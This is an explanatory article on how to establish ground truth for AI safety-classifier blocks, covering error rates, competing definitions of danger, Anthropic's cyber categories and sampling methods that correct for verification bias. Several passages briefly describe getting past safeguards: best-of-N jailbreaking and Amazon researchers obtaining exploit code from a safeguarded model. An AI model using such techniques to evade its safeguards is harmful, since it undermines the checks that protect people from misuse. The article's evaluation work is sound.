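# Establishing ground truth for whether blocked AI requests were really dangerous

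## How AI requests get blocked and how errors are counted

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, check users' requests and stop some before the user receives a full answer. The checks mainly target a few severe dangers, especially help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. They sometimes stop harmless requests and let dangerous ones through. To count these errors, somebody has to decide which requests really were dangerous. Machine-learning researchers use the term ground truth for the answers they treat as correct when they score a system, and the judgment on a single request is its reference label.

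Both kinds of error can do harm. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released a model called Claude Fable 5. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how a reporter asked it "What is protein?" the next day and was moved to a weaker model. Anthropic had expected such complaints. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to launch with almost all biology queries blocked because the model could give a malicious user abilities available nowhere else. Even after loosening the filter in August, Anthropic did not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development.

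The harm from missing dangerous use is easier to see in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) documents a suspected Russian espionage operation that used Claude models against more than 20 organisations, and an extortion crew that stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. Anthropic found no such hacking on Fable 5, which could mean that filters blocked it or that nobody noticed it.

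### The kinds of block and the records they leave

In the simplest kind of block, the model itself declines a request, as its developers trained it to do, and says so in a sentence or two. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists these refusals as standard text responses. They carry no code, so anyone counting them has to recognise them from the wording. The threshold for refusal can also vary between users. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was trained so that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, can make it more cautious with users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The same request may then be answered for one person and refused for another, and a reviewer who sees only the text could not tell why.

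Other blocks come from a classifier, an automated system (often a smaller AI model) that scores a request or an answer for danger and triggers a block if the score is above a threshold. When a classifier stops a request to one of Anthropic's recent models, the developer's program receives an ordinary successful response with the stop reason "refusal", so a developer who monitors only for errors will count none of these blocks. The response usually also names a category. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a general category for the rest. The category for competing models enforces a restriction in Anthropic's commercial terms, so a reviewer studying danger should remove those blocks before counting.

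Google's Gemini models return an error instead. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the code "safety" can mean that a filter stopped either the request or the answer, but Google's documentation for its cloud service describes records that use different fields for the two cases. The difference matters because a reviewer needs to know which text set off the filter.

The text that triggers a block may not be the user's own. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results. An earlier filter, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, looked for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns developers that it could be set off by git commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits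 that identify versions of code. Someone who reads only the last message in such a conversation may miss the text that caused the block.

Requests are sometimes blocked for reasons that have little to do with their content. OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access when suspicious activity across a customer's traffic passes a threshold. Requests then return the error code "cyber_policy", according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. A request for a soup recipe could in principle be blocked this way because of what the same customer sent the day before. The block is plainly a mistake if the request is judged alone, but it may not be if it is judged as a decision about the customer. OpenAI can also run additional checks on every request from an account with a lot of recent risky-looking activity. It tells users that a safety notice does not by itself mean they broke its policies.

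A classifier can also score the answer while the model is writing it, so part of the answer may already exist when the request is blocked. Anthropic tells developers to discard any text that arrived before the block. OpenAI sometimes holds back the whole answer while it runs a further check, and if the answer fails, the user sees none of it. These partial or withheld answers are the best available evidence of what the model was about to provide, if the company has kept them for reviewers to examine.

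In a fallback, the company sends the blocked request to a less capable model. When Fable 5's classifiers block a biology request, it goes to Claude Opus 5, and the user sees a notice and an answer labelled with that model's name. The log for developers records both models and the category of the refusal. The weaker model wrote the recorded answer, so it may be much less useful to an attacker than the one the filter prevented.

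Fallbacks also make blocks harder to count. When a developer has switched on Anthropic's automatic fallback, later turns of the conversation can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Anthropic notes that these turns carry no fallback marker, since no model declined them, so a ten-turn conversation might count as one block or as ten. By contrast, a single turn by an agent (a model that carries out tasks in many steps) can produce several refusals if the agent has handed parts of the work to subagents.

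A count of blocks would miss some interventions. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a classifier can add instructions that steer the model's answer. Anthropic had also planned to lower the quality of Fable 5's answers on AI development without telling the user, but it switched to a visible fallback after an outcry, as Understanding AI reported.

Banning an account is the bluntest measure. It blocks requests that haven't been written yet, so a reviewer can judge only the account's earlier history. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Over the same months it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. Neither percentage works as an error rate. Anthropic tells users that it also bans accounts for signing up from an unsupported location or breaking its terms of service,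 so many bans may have had nothing to do with danger. Most banned users also never appealed, and the figures don't show why.

A reviewer can check a block only while its records still exist. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations from consumer accounts for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. In the later years, there may be a score with no text to check it against. Some business customers normally have their data deleted at once, but Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for the strongest models, with longer storage for flagged material. Only a small group of approved staff may read the retained data. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. For customers with zero data retention, it keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing, and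 its staff cannot review them, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Blocks on that traffic therefore mostly go unlabeled.

### Four outcomes and five rates

Suppose that a company does have the records. An invented dataset makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A service receives 1,000,000 requests, and its classifiers block 1,000 of them. Experts read the blocked requests and judge 100 to be dangerous and 900 not. Another 20 dangerous requests got through. (In real life somebody would have to find those 20 among 999,000 allowed requests; here they are simply given.) Each request then has one of four outcomes:

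| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocked** | 100 rightly blocked | 900 wrongly blocked | 1,000 |
| **Allowed** | 20 wrongly allowed | 998,980 rightly allowed | 999,000 |
| **Total** | 120 | 999,880 | 1,000,000 |

A wrongly blocked request is a false positive, and a wrongly allowed one is a false negative. The usual rates all come from dividing one number in this table by another:

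| Rate | Formula | Invented dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | blocked ÷ all requests | 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly blocked ÷ all blocked | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| False-positive rate | wrongly blocked ÷ all not dangerous | 900 / 999,880 ≈ 0.09% |
| Specificity | rightly allowed ÷ all not dangerous | 998,980 / 999,880 ≈ 99.91% |
| Recall | rightly blocked ÷ all dangerous | 100 / 120 ≈ 83% |

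Nine in ten blocks were wrong, but the false-positive rate is under 0.1%. Both figures count the same 900 wrongly blocked requests. The false discovery rate divides them by the 1,000 blocks, and the false-positive rate divides them by nearly a million harmless requests, almost all of which no classifier would flag. Someone whose request was just blocked needs the false discovery rate to judge how likely it is that the filter was wrong. The false-positive rate is the better guide to how often harmless requests in general are blocked.

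The two are tied together by the flag rate and the base rate, which is the share of requests that are dangerous before any filter acts (here 120 in a million, or 0.012%):

false-positive rate = false discovery rate × flag rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

With a base rate this low, the last term has little effect, and the false-positive rate is roughly 90% of 0.1%. The false-positive rate can therefore barely exceed the flag rate, however badly the filter performs. If the experts had found all 1,000 blocked requests harmless, the false-positive rate would have been 0.1%. If they had found 500 of them dangerous, it would have been 0.05%, and the false discovery rate would have dropped to 50%. As long as nearly all its traffic is harmless, a company that blocks one request in a thousand can promise a false-positive rate of about 0.1% or less without labeling any requests.

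Recall depends heavily on how many dangerous requests got through. If 200 had got through instead of 20, recall would fall from 83% to 33%, while the false-positive rate would still round to 0.09%. The false discovery rate would not change, because it is calculated only from blocked requests.

The choice of rate can also affect what customers pay. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers refuse before the model has written anything, including those in the biology category. It tells developers that the charged categories are those where it measures "low volumes of false positives", and its help page describes them as those where its "false positive rates are lowest". A volume is a count, while a rate depends on what that count is divided by. Either description could fit a category in which most blocks are wrong, as the invented dataset shows, so a biologist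 billed for a refused request has good reason to ask about the false discovery rate.

### Why a spam filter is easier to test

Researchers worked out much of this error counting on simpler problems, such as email spam. In 2005 and 2006 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST, included a test of spam filters. *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2006) describes the method. The filter receives messages in the order they were sent and labels each one spam or "ham" (wanted mail), and the testers compare its labels with a gold standard that people have settled. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) gives the main measures as the percentage of ham that the filter misclassified (the false-positive rate) and the percentage of spam that it misclassified (one minus recall).

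*TREC 2005 Spam Track* (Cormack and Lynam, 2005) simulated an ideal user who reports every mistake immediately, to imitate the feedback a spam filter gets in use. Real users are less diligent, but the simulation is reasonable because a person can open both the inbox and the spam folder and see what the filter did. Even so, the labels took a lot of work. Virus Bulletin cautioned that a lack of complaints does not prove that a filter classified a message correctly, and that discarding the hard cases biases the result. Both warnings apply to blocked AI requests, where even an ideal user could not report every mistake.

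A blocked request leaves an incomplete record, unlike a message in a spam folder, because the model never finished or never began its answer. A question about growing a virus might have drawn a textbook paragraph or a working laboratory procedure, and the danger depends mostly on which it would have been.

The danger of a request also depends partly on what the user intends, whereas the recipient of an email can decide whether it is spam. Anthropic notes that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. People with bad intentions can present their work as research of this kind. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had banned accounts linked to biological research whose users had disguised the purpose of that research. It withheld the researchers' names partly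 because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. If the company's own investigators could not determine those aims, a reviewer who sees only a single prompt probably can't determine a user's aims either.

Real-world outcomes also give poor feedback on which requests were dangerous. People recognise most spam at a glance, but harm from a dangerous answer is rare, might come months later, and might never be traced to a particular conversation. Some attacks can't be recognised from a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an example Anthropic gives, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. A reviewer who sees only one variation may take it for an oddly worded question.

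Experts can agree on every fact about a request and still disagree about whether to call it dangerous. One may be judging how likely harm is, and another how bad it would be. Google blocks content based on the probability that it is unsafe, not on its severity, and illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might be scored as more probably unsafe, though many people would think the second worse. In biology, experts often disagree about dual-use work, which can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic deliberately blocks much of this work on Fable 5, along with a safety margin of requests that it expects to be harmless. An expert who counts all dual-use virology as dangerous will find far fewer mistaken blocks in the same log than one who counts only requests that would help somebody build a weapon. In the invented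 dataset, each blocked request relabeled from "not dangerous" to "dangerous" lowers the false discovery rate by a tenth of a percentage point, with no change to the filter.

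## Deciding what counts as really dangerous

In the invented dataset, experts judged 100 of the 1,000 blocked requests to be dangerous, but they could do so only after someone had defined "dangerous". A request might be dangerous because it falls in a category the rules forbid, because the user means harm, because the answer would give uplift (help toward causing harm beyond what the person could get elsewhere), or because harm would actually result.

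Suppose that a virologist asks an AI model how viruses adapt to new host species. Scientists who monitor animal viruses study this to judge which ones might spread to people. Someone trying to make a virus more dangerous would want to know it too. The label on her question depends on the definition:

| Definition | Evidence a reviewer needs | The virologist's question |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden category | The request and the rules in force at the time | Dangerous, if the rules cover virology |
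| Harmful intent | Who the user is and what the answer is for | Not dangerous |
| Uplift | The answer the model would have given, and what other sources offered | Depends on the detail in the answer |
| Resulting harm | What would have happened if the answer had arrived | Almost certainly not dangerous |

The category definition is the easiest to apply because a reviewer needs only the request and a rulebook, but it has to be the right rulebook. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that meeting a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of the policy. But the blog post *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* quotes an error message from Anthropic's coding tool saying that a user's request appeared to violate that policy. Anthropic approved the user for dual-use security work a few days after they applied. The border of a category can also be unclear.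 When Anthropic restricted help with "frontier LLM development" on Fable 5, an AI safety researcher wrote in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) that almost nobody in the researcher's circle could tell whether their own work would count.

Most people probably judge whether a block was a mistake by the sender's intent. By that standard, a filter is wrong to block a virologist who means no harm and right to block an impostor who does. If both send exactly the same words, a classifier or reviewer with only the text to go on must get one of them wrong.

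To judge uplift, reviewers need to know what the model would have written and what the user could have found without it, for instance with a search engine. They must also decide whose uplift to measure, since a virologist may already know most of the answer while a novice could learn a lot from the same text. Because the worry is malicious actors, a reviewer has to imagine one and assume some level of skill.

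A request could be judged dangerous if answering it would have led to harm. This standard comes closest to measuring what the filters are meant to prevent, but nobody can observe the harm, because the block stops it from happening. Judging requests this way would also make almost every block look like a mistake. Harm follows only if the user wants to cause it, the answer is correct, and the user gets the materials and succeeds before anyone intervenes. Most would-be attackers would fail at some point, so if a filter stopped a thousand of them and only one would have caused an epidemic, 999 of its blocks would count as errors.

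Reviewers can estimate the risk of harm instead. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had an AI model grade unsafe answers on a four-level scale that combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. They describe the top level as covering any answer whose worst-case harm is severe, and the bottom level as covering any answer for which harm is extremely unlikely. An answer with a tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe fits both. Many of the biology requests that companies worry about are of this kind, so reviewers would need a rule for them before using such a scale.

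### Anthropic's four cybersecurity categories

After it redeployed Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of the cybersecurity requests that its classifiers should and shouldn't block. The list has four categories. The last column of this table divides the 1,000 blocks in the invented dataset among them:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 | Invented blocks |
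|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, denial-of-service attacks | Block all | 30 |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block for now | 70 |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, block a large fraction | 300 |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow | 600 |

(Penetration testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.)

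For Fable, Anthropic prohibits activities that would help attackers far more than defenders. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of these techniques, including ways of evading antivirus software, but blocks them anyway because they can do so much damage. Anthropic defines the category more strictly for its other models in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, where it describes prohibited activities as almost always malicious, with little or no legitimate use in defence. Testing whether a client's antivirus software can be fooled would fit the Fable list but arguably not this stricter description.

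Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful high-risk requests differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The text of the request often contains neither fact. Anthropic therefore planned to block the whole category until it had better ways to restrict access to people it trusts. Its *Cyber Verification Program* now sorts approved users into three tiers. A firm in the "Red Team Access" tier can use Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, to write exploits, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Reviewers who apply Anthropic's rules therefore need to know which model a request was sent to and which tier the user was in. Some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain prohibited in every tier.

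The number of mistaken blocks depends on where the reviewers draw the line between these categories:

| Counted as dangerous | Rightly blocked | Wrongly blocked | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited only | 30 | 970 | 97% |
| Prohibited and high-risk | 100 | 900 | 90% |
| Everything except benign | 400 | 600 | 60% |

The middle row uses the definition that gave the original dataset its 100 dangerous requests. The filter blocks the same requests in all three rows. If the experts record each request's category and not just "dangerous" or "not dangerous", anyone can recalculate the rate with a different definition of "dangerous".

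A company that chose the bottom row because it wanted a flattering figure would also have to count every low-risk request that got through as a miss. If the 300 blocked low-risk requests were 30% of all low-risk requests, another 700 got through. Adding the 20 dangerous requests that the filter missed in the original dataset makes 720 misses, and recall falls from 83% to 36% (400 out of 1,120). The company could avoid this only by using a broad definition of danger for its false positives and a narrow one for its recall. Readers should check that both figures use the same definition.

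### Blocks that are intended but mistaken

Many of the blocks in the bottom two categories would be deliberate, because the safety margin is meant to block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and that the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin helps the classifiers miss fewer harmful requests. It also limits the damage from some jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards), because a user who finds a small gap in the filter may reach only the harmless requests in the margin. The drawback is that the margin also blocks people with ordinary requests, such as a programmer who wants help with debugging.

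A classifier that blocks a request in the margin is working as its developers intended, but the request was probably harmless. Anthropic calls such blocks false positives. It is less clear about whether blocking a low-risk dual-use request also counts as one. It places some of these requests in the margin, but in the same explanation it describes false positives as "genuinely benign prompts being blocked". In the invented dataset, the false discovery rate could therefore be 60% or 90%, depending on whether these blocks count. Reviewers can avoid the confusion by recording separately whether the developer meant to block a request and whether they themselves judge it dangerous. The first label helps an engineer tune the classifier, and the second helps someone decide whether the margin is too wide.

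A developer can also change which requests it intends to block. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the new model's cybersecurity safeguards block "60% fewer false positives than before", partly because Anthropic now allows users to search for software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use). Anthropic meant to block some of those searches under the old rules, so they became false positives only when the rules changed. If 40 of the 70 high-risk blocks in the invented dataset were such searches, the new rules would raise the false discovery rate for the old log from 90% to 94%. The new filter would then get credit for removing those 40 mistakes.

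In its announcement, Anthropic also describes the improvement as about 60% fewer "interventions" per session for users of its coding tool. An intervention is any block, right or wrong. Anthropic could measure that drop without labeling any requests, but measuring a 60% drop in false positives requires knowing which blocks were mistakes.

### When a blocked virologist counts as a success

In its August 2026 post on biology, Anthropic defines false positives as cases where "classifiers fire on out-of-scope content". Dual-use virology is in scope, so blocking the virologist's question about host adaptation is not a false positive, even if everyone involved knows she is a legitimate scientist. The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% but kept dual-use virology in scope. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that the company's newest Fable model still sends many biology queries to less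 capable models.

Anthropic uses "false positive" more loosely elsewhere in the August post, where it says the original filter frustrated "legitimate biology users" by producing many false positives. The virologist is surely a legitimate biology user, so blocking her question would count as a false positive in that passage, even though another paragraph would treat the block as correct.

Anthropic blocks some helpful requests mainly because a malicious user could make the same request. When it launched Fable 5, it gave an example from gene therapy, in which doctors use a modified virus to carry genes into a patient's cells. Its researchers asked AI models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Models of Fable 5's class did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. A drug developer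 could use this ability to design a treatment, and a malicious user might use it to design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, because models had become better at real scientific work and well-resourced groups might try to use them. It also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes. A scientist in such a programme could write much like the virologist. Anthropic decided that the possible harm from helping such a scientist was too great, and that blocking too much was better than delaying the whole model by weeks or months.

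This is a reasonable argument for blocking the virologist, but a weaker one for leaving her out of the error count. A company may be right to accept some harm to legitimate users, but people still need to know how much harm there is. If reviewers label by scope, a virologist who gets a worse answer every day for a year is never counted as a false positive.

Judging blocks by scope helps the engineers who build the classifier, because they can teach it to recognise virology but not to tell an honest virologist from a dishonest one who sends the same words. Counting only out-of-scope blocks as errors gives them a list they can fix. But the developer also chooses the scope. If Anthropic declared all of biology to be in scope, blocking "What is protein?" would become a correct decision, and false positives would fall even though no user got a better answer. In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio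 for everyone*, a critic argues that technological development is inherently dual-use. If that is right, calling a topic dual-use doesn't settle where the scope should end, and somebody still has to decide how much risk is too much.

Biology is among the categories with Anthropic's lowest false-positive rates, yet according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a large fraction of dual-use biology queries fall back. The choice of definition might also explain this, since both statements can be true if Anthropic counts those fallbacks as correct.

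### Uplift and the Amazon report

The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release in June 2026. Officials had learned of a report that Amazon researchers had gotten past the model's safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

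Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that many, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight weaker models that it names, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had reached only routine defensive work that fell within its safety margin. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

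The requests in the Amazon report were not dangerous by the uplift definition, because an attacker could have got the same help from a model that was already available. They were not dangerous by the intent definition either, because the researchers were testing the safeguards. They may count as dangerous by the category definition, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use.

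Anthropic's classifiers are also supposed to account for uplift. Anthropic treats the search for a vulnerability as high-risk if other widely available models can't find the flaw, and as low-risk if they can. Two users could use identical words to ask Fable 5 to examine different programs, and the correct labels would depend on how well hidden the flaws were. A reviewer couldn't know that from the requests, so someone would have to run other models on both programs.

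Such a comparison should also measure how much work each model saves an attacker, not just whether it can find a flaw. A weaker model may find a flaw once in fifty attempts, among dozens of false alarms, while a stronger one finds it immediately. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks allows for this by scoring the gain in capability from 0 to 4. The top score is for output that matches an expert's or greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if the attacker needs expertise to tell the good output from the bad. Anthropic's account of the Amazon case includes neither these scores nor the weaker models' success rates. The company also ran the comparison itself while the controls were keeping its product off the market, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

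Uplift also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, before any other tool could, it would have helped an attacker a lot, but the same finding today gives an attacker nothing because every scanner already detects it. Reviewers judging whether a filter was right to block a request in June should therefore compare the answer with the tools available in June. If they use December's better tools as the baseline, they will count more blocks as false positives.

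Although Anthropic considered the reported behaviour low-risk, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The change also made the filter flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A reviewer who labels requests by uplift would count many of the new blocks as mistakes, including some blocks of the technique itself.

### Judging the answer instead of the user

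OpenAI has moved away from sorting requests by what the user seems to want. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that developers had traditionally trained models either to help as fully as possible or to refuse outright, depending on whether the rules allowed the prompt. Yuan and colleagues show how badly this can fail. They gave OpenAI's o3 model two prompts asking for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material remotely. The model answered one in full and refused the other, which was worded slightly more suspiciously. A reviewer who judged the prompts by apparent intent might well make the same mistake.

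For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced what it calls safe completions. The model learns to give a full answer when a request is harmless, a general answer without practical detail when a full one would be risky, and a refusal with safer suggestions when even a general answer would break the rules. During training, each answer receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is the two multiplied together:

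reward = *h* × *s*

A detailed answer that seriously breaks the rules has *s* = 0, so it scores 0 however helpful it is. A general answer with *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.6 scores 0.6. The model therefore scores highest by helping as much as it can without breaking the rules.

OpenAI also moved that line in its rules on illicit behaviour. Its reviewers used to check whether the user wanted advice or instructions for wrongdoing. They now look for "meaningful facilitation", meaning that the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting help can both count. This is close to uplift, but graders check the answer against OpenAI's policy and don't necessarily compare it with what other tools offer. Intent still matters in one case, when the user states it openly. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give them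 even general information that it would give to someone else.

Under these rules, the virologist could get an overview of host adaptation but not a detailed laboratory procedure. Her question is dangerous only if the model would answer it in too much detail, so the right label depends on the model as well as the question. To compare models, Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had each model answer every prompt four times. On dual-use prompts, GPT-5's thinking model gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3. Those two models differ in many ways, but the researchers also compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained on safe completions was again safer on dual-use prompts.

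Unsafe answers also vary in how much harm they could do. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the researchers rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Reviewers who labeled all of these answers simply "unsafe" would miss most of that difference.

Reviewers can judge an answer without guessing who asked for it. In a separate test on 2,000 prompts, Yuan and colleagues asked people to rate answers without showing them OpenAI's policy, and these reviewers also found GPT-5 safer than o3, rating 90% of its answers safe against 85% for o3. But many blocked requests have no answer to judge. A model can also answer the same question safely on one attempt and unsafely on the next. If three of the model's four answers to the virologist would have been harmless and one would not, reviewers must decide whether a one-in-four chance is enough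 to call her question dangerous.

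## Choosing which requests to label

In the invented dataset, experts read all 1,000 blocked requests, and the 20 dangerous requests that got through were simply given. A real company can afford to label only a small share of its traffic, and its choice determines which error rates it can work out:

| Requests labeled | What reviewers can estimate | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of blocks | False discovery rate and, roughly, false-positive rate | Recall |
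| Random sample of allowed requests | Recall, if the sample is enormous | Recall, if the sample is a realistic size |
| Allowed requests with high classifier scores | How many dangerous requests narrowly got through | How many got through with low scores |
| Appeals and complaints | Which particular decisions to reverse | Any rate for users in general |

### Labeling only the blocked requests

Suppose reviewers pick 200 of the 1,000 blocks at random and find 20 dangerous requests. They can estimate that 10% of all the blocks were right, within about 4 percentage points. (This is a 95% confidence interval, meaning that about 95 in 100 ranges calculated this way would contain the true figure.) The false discovery rate is therefore between 86% and 94%. Multiplying it by the flag rate of 0.1% gives a false-positive rate close to 0.09%.

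The 4-point margin is only right if the 200 requests are more or less independent. If one biologist sent 300 of the 1,000 blocked requests in one afternoon, about 60 of the sampled requests would be hers. Most of those would probably get the same label, so the real margin would be wider. Reviewers can reduce the problem by sampling users first and then a request or two from each, as long as they weight the results by how many blocked requests each user had.

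These labels can't show how many dangerous requests the filter missed. The filter blocked all 20 dangerous requests in the sample, so recall calculated from the sample would be 100%, when the true figure is 83%.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only to men who score above a threshold on a blood test, so there is little information about how many men below it have cancer. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the bias with an invented screening programme in which 500 patients have a scan:

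| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Disease found | Estimate if all had a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of the 55 with the disease, or 91%. But three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for this in 1983, which applies the disease rate among the biopsied patients in each group to the whole group. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had the disease, which gives about 67 cases among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. An eighth of the biopsied patients with normal scans had it, which gives 50 cases among all 400 with normal scans. The scan therefore detects 67 of 117 cases, so its recall falls from 91% to 57%, while its specificity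 rises from 58% to 91%.

For blocked requests, the correction is:

recall = (*B* × *b*) ÷ (*B* × *b* + *A* × *a*)

Here *B* is the number of blocked requests and *b* is the share of labeled blocks that reviewers judged dangerous. *A* and *a* are the same figures for allowed requests. If reviewers haven't labeled any allowed requests, they don't know *a* and can't use the formula.

The correction also assumes that, among people with the same test result, those who get checked are chosen at random (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011, *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*). Researchers can't test this assumption from the data, because the information that would reveal a problem is missing.

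A company could easily break this assumption. Its staff might already have read 1,000 allowed requests while investigating suspicious accounts, and found 5 dangerous ones. Applying that rate to all 999,000 allowed requests would give an estimate of 4,995 misses and an apparent recall of 2%. But requests from suspicious accounts are poor evidence about ordinary traffic.

### Random samples of allowed traffic

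A random sample of allowed requests satisfies the assumption, but dangerous requests are so rare that the sample has to be huge. If 20 of 999,000 allowed requests are dangerous, labeling 10,000 finds 0.2 of them on average. About four samples in five would contain none, and the formula would again give a recall of 100%. Finding one dangerous request would lower the estimate to 50%, and finding two would lower it to 33%, so no sample of this size can produce an estimate near the true 83%.

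Finding no dangerous requests in a random sample still limits how many the filter is likely to have missed. If reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen allowed requests and find none, the true rate among allowed requests is probably below 3 in 10,000. For a filter that allowed a million requests and correctly blocked 100 dangerous ones, that means fewer than about 300 misses and recall of at least about 25%. A company could therefore truthfully announce that its reviewers had checked 10,000 allowed requests and found nothing dangerous, even if its filter had missed three-quarters of the dangerous requests it received.

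Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published medical studies. One study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected recall of 100% because doctors examined only a few women with negative results and found no missed cases among them. Finding one missed case would have cut the figure to 70%. In a study of prostate screening, doctors found no cancer among men under 60 with very low scores on the blood test. Using data from a trial that biopsied men regardless of their score, Cronin and Vickers estimated that the study had missed well over 100 cancers in that group.

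Bootstrapping, a common way to calculate a margin of error by repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't solve this. If the original sample contains no missed cases, none of the resamples will either, so they will all have perfect recall.

Cronin and Vickers suggest checking enough randomly chosen negatives to find a reasonable number of misses. In medicine, that means giving biopsies to people with no sign of disease. Reading an allowed request causes no physical harm, but it costs money and intrudes on the user's privacy. In the invented dataset, reviewers would need to read about 500,000 allowed requests to find 10 misses.

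Since experts can't read that many, a company might have them check the blocked requests and use a cheaper method for the allowed ones. This creates a different bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better check for positive results than for negative ones makes both recall and specificity look too high. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple test for elbow fractures, in which patients who failed the test were meant to have an X-ray and those who passed got a follow-up phone call. But 181 of the patients who passed had an X-ray anyway, and using those X-rays to correct the results showed that passing the test was less reassuring than the study had reported. A company that mixes methods should therefore also put some of the allowed requests through full expert review.

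### Looking where the misses are likely to be

Reviewers can find misses with fewer labels by using the classifier's scores. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed requests are among the 5,000 highest-scoring allowed requests, just below the threshold for a block. If reviewers label a random 1,000 of those, they will find about 3. Because they labeled one in five, they multiply by 5, which gives the correct estimate of 15. This method is called stratified sampling. Reviewers divide the traffic into groups, called strata, sample each at its own rate, and weight the results to account for the different rates.

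An unlucky sample might contain 1 dangerous request or 5, which would make the recall estimate 95% or 80%. Either estimate is still far more useful than one that can only be 100%, 50% or 33%, and it takes a tenth as many labels.

The other 5 missed requests are among the 994,000 with lower scores. If reviewers ignore that group, they will estimate recall at 87% instead of 83%. If they label 1,000 requests from it, they will almost certainly find none of the 5. But if they did find one, it would count as 994 missed requests, and the estimate of recall would fall to 9%.

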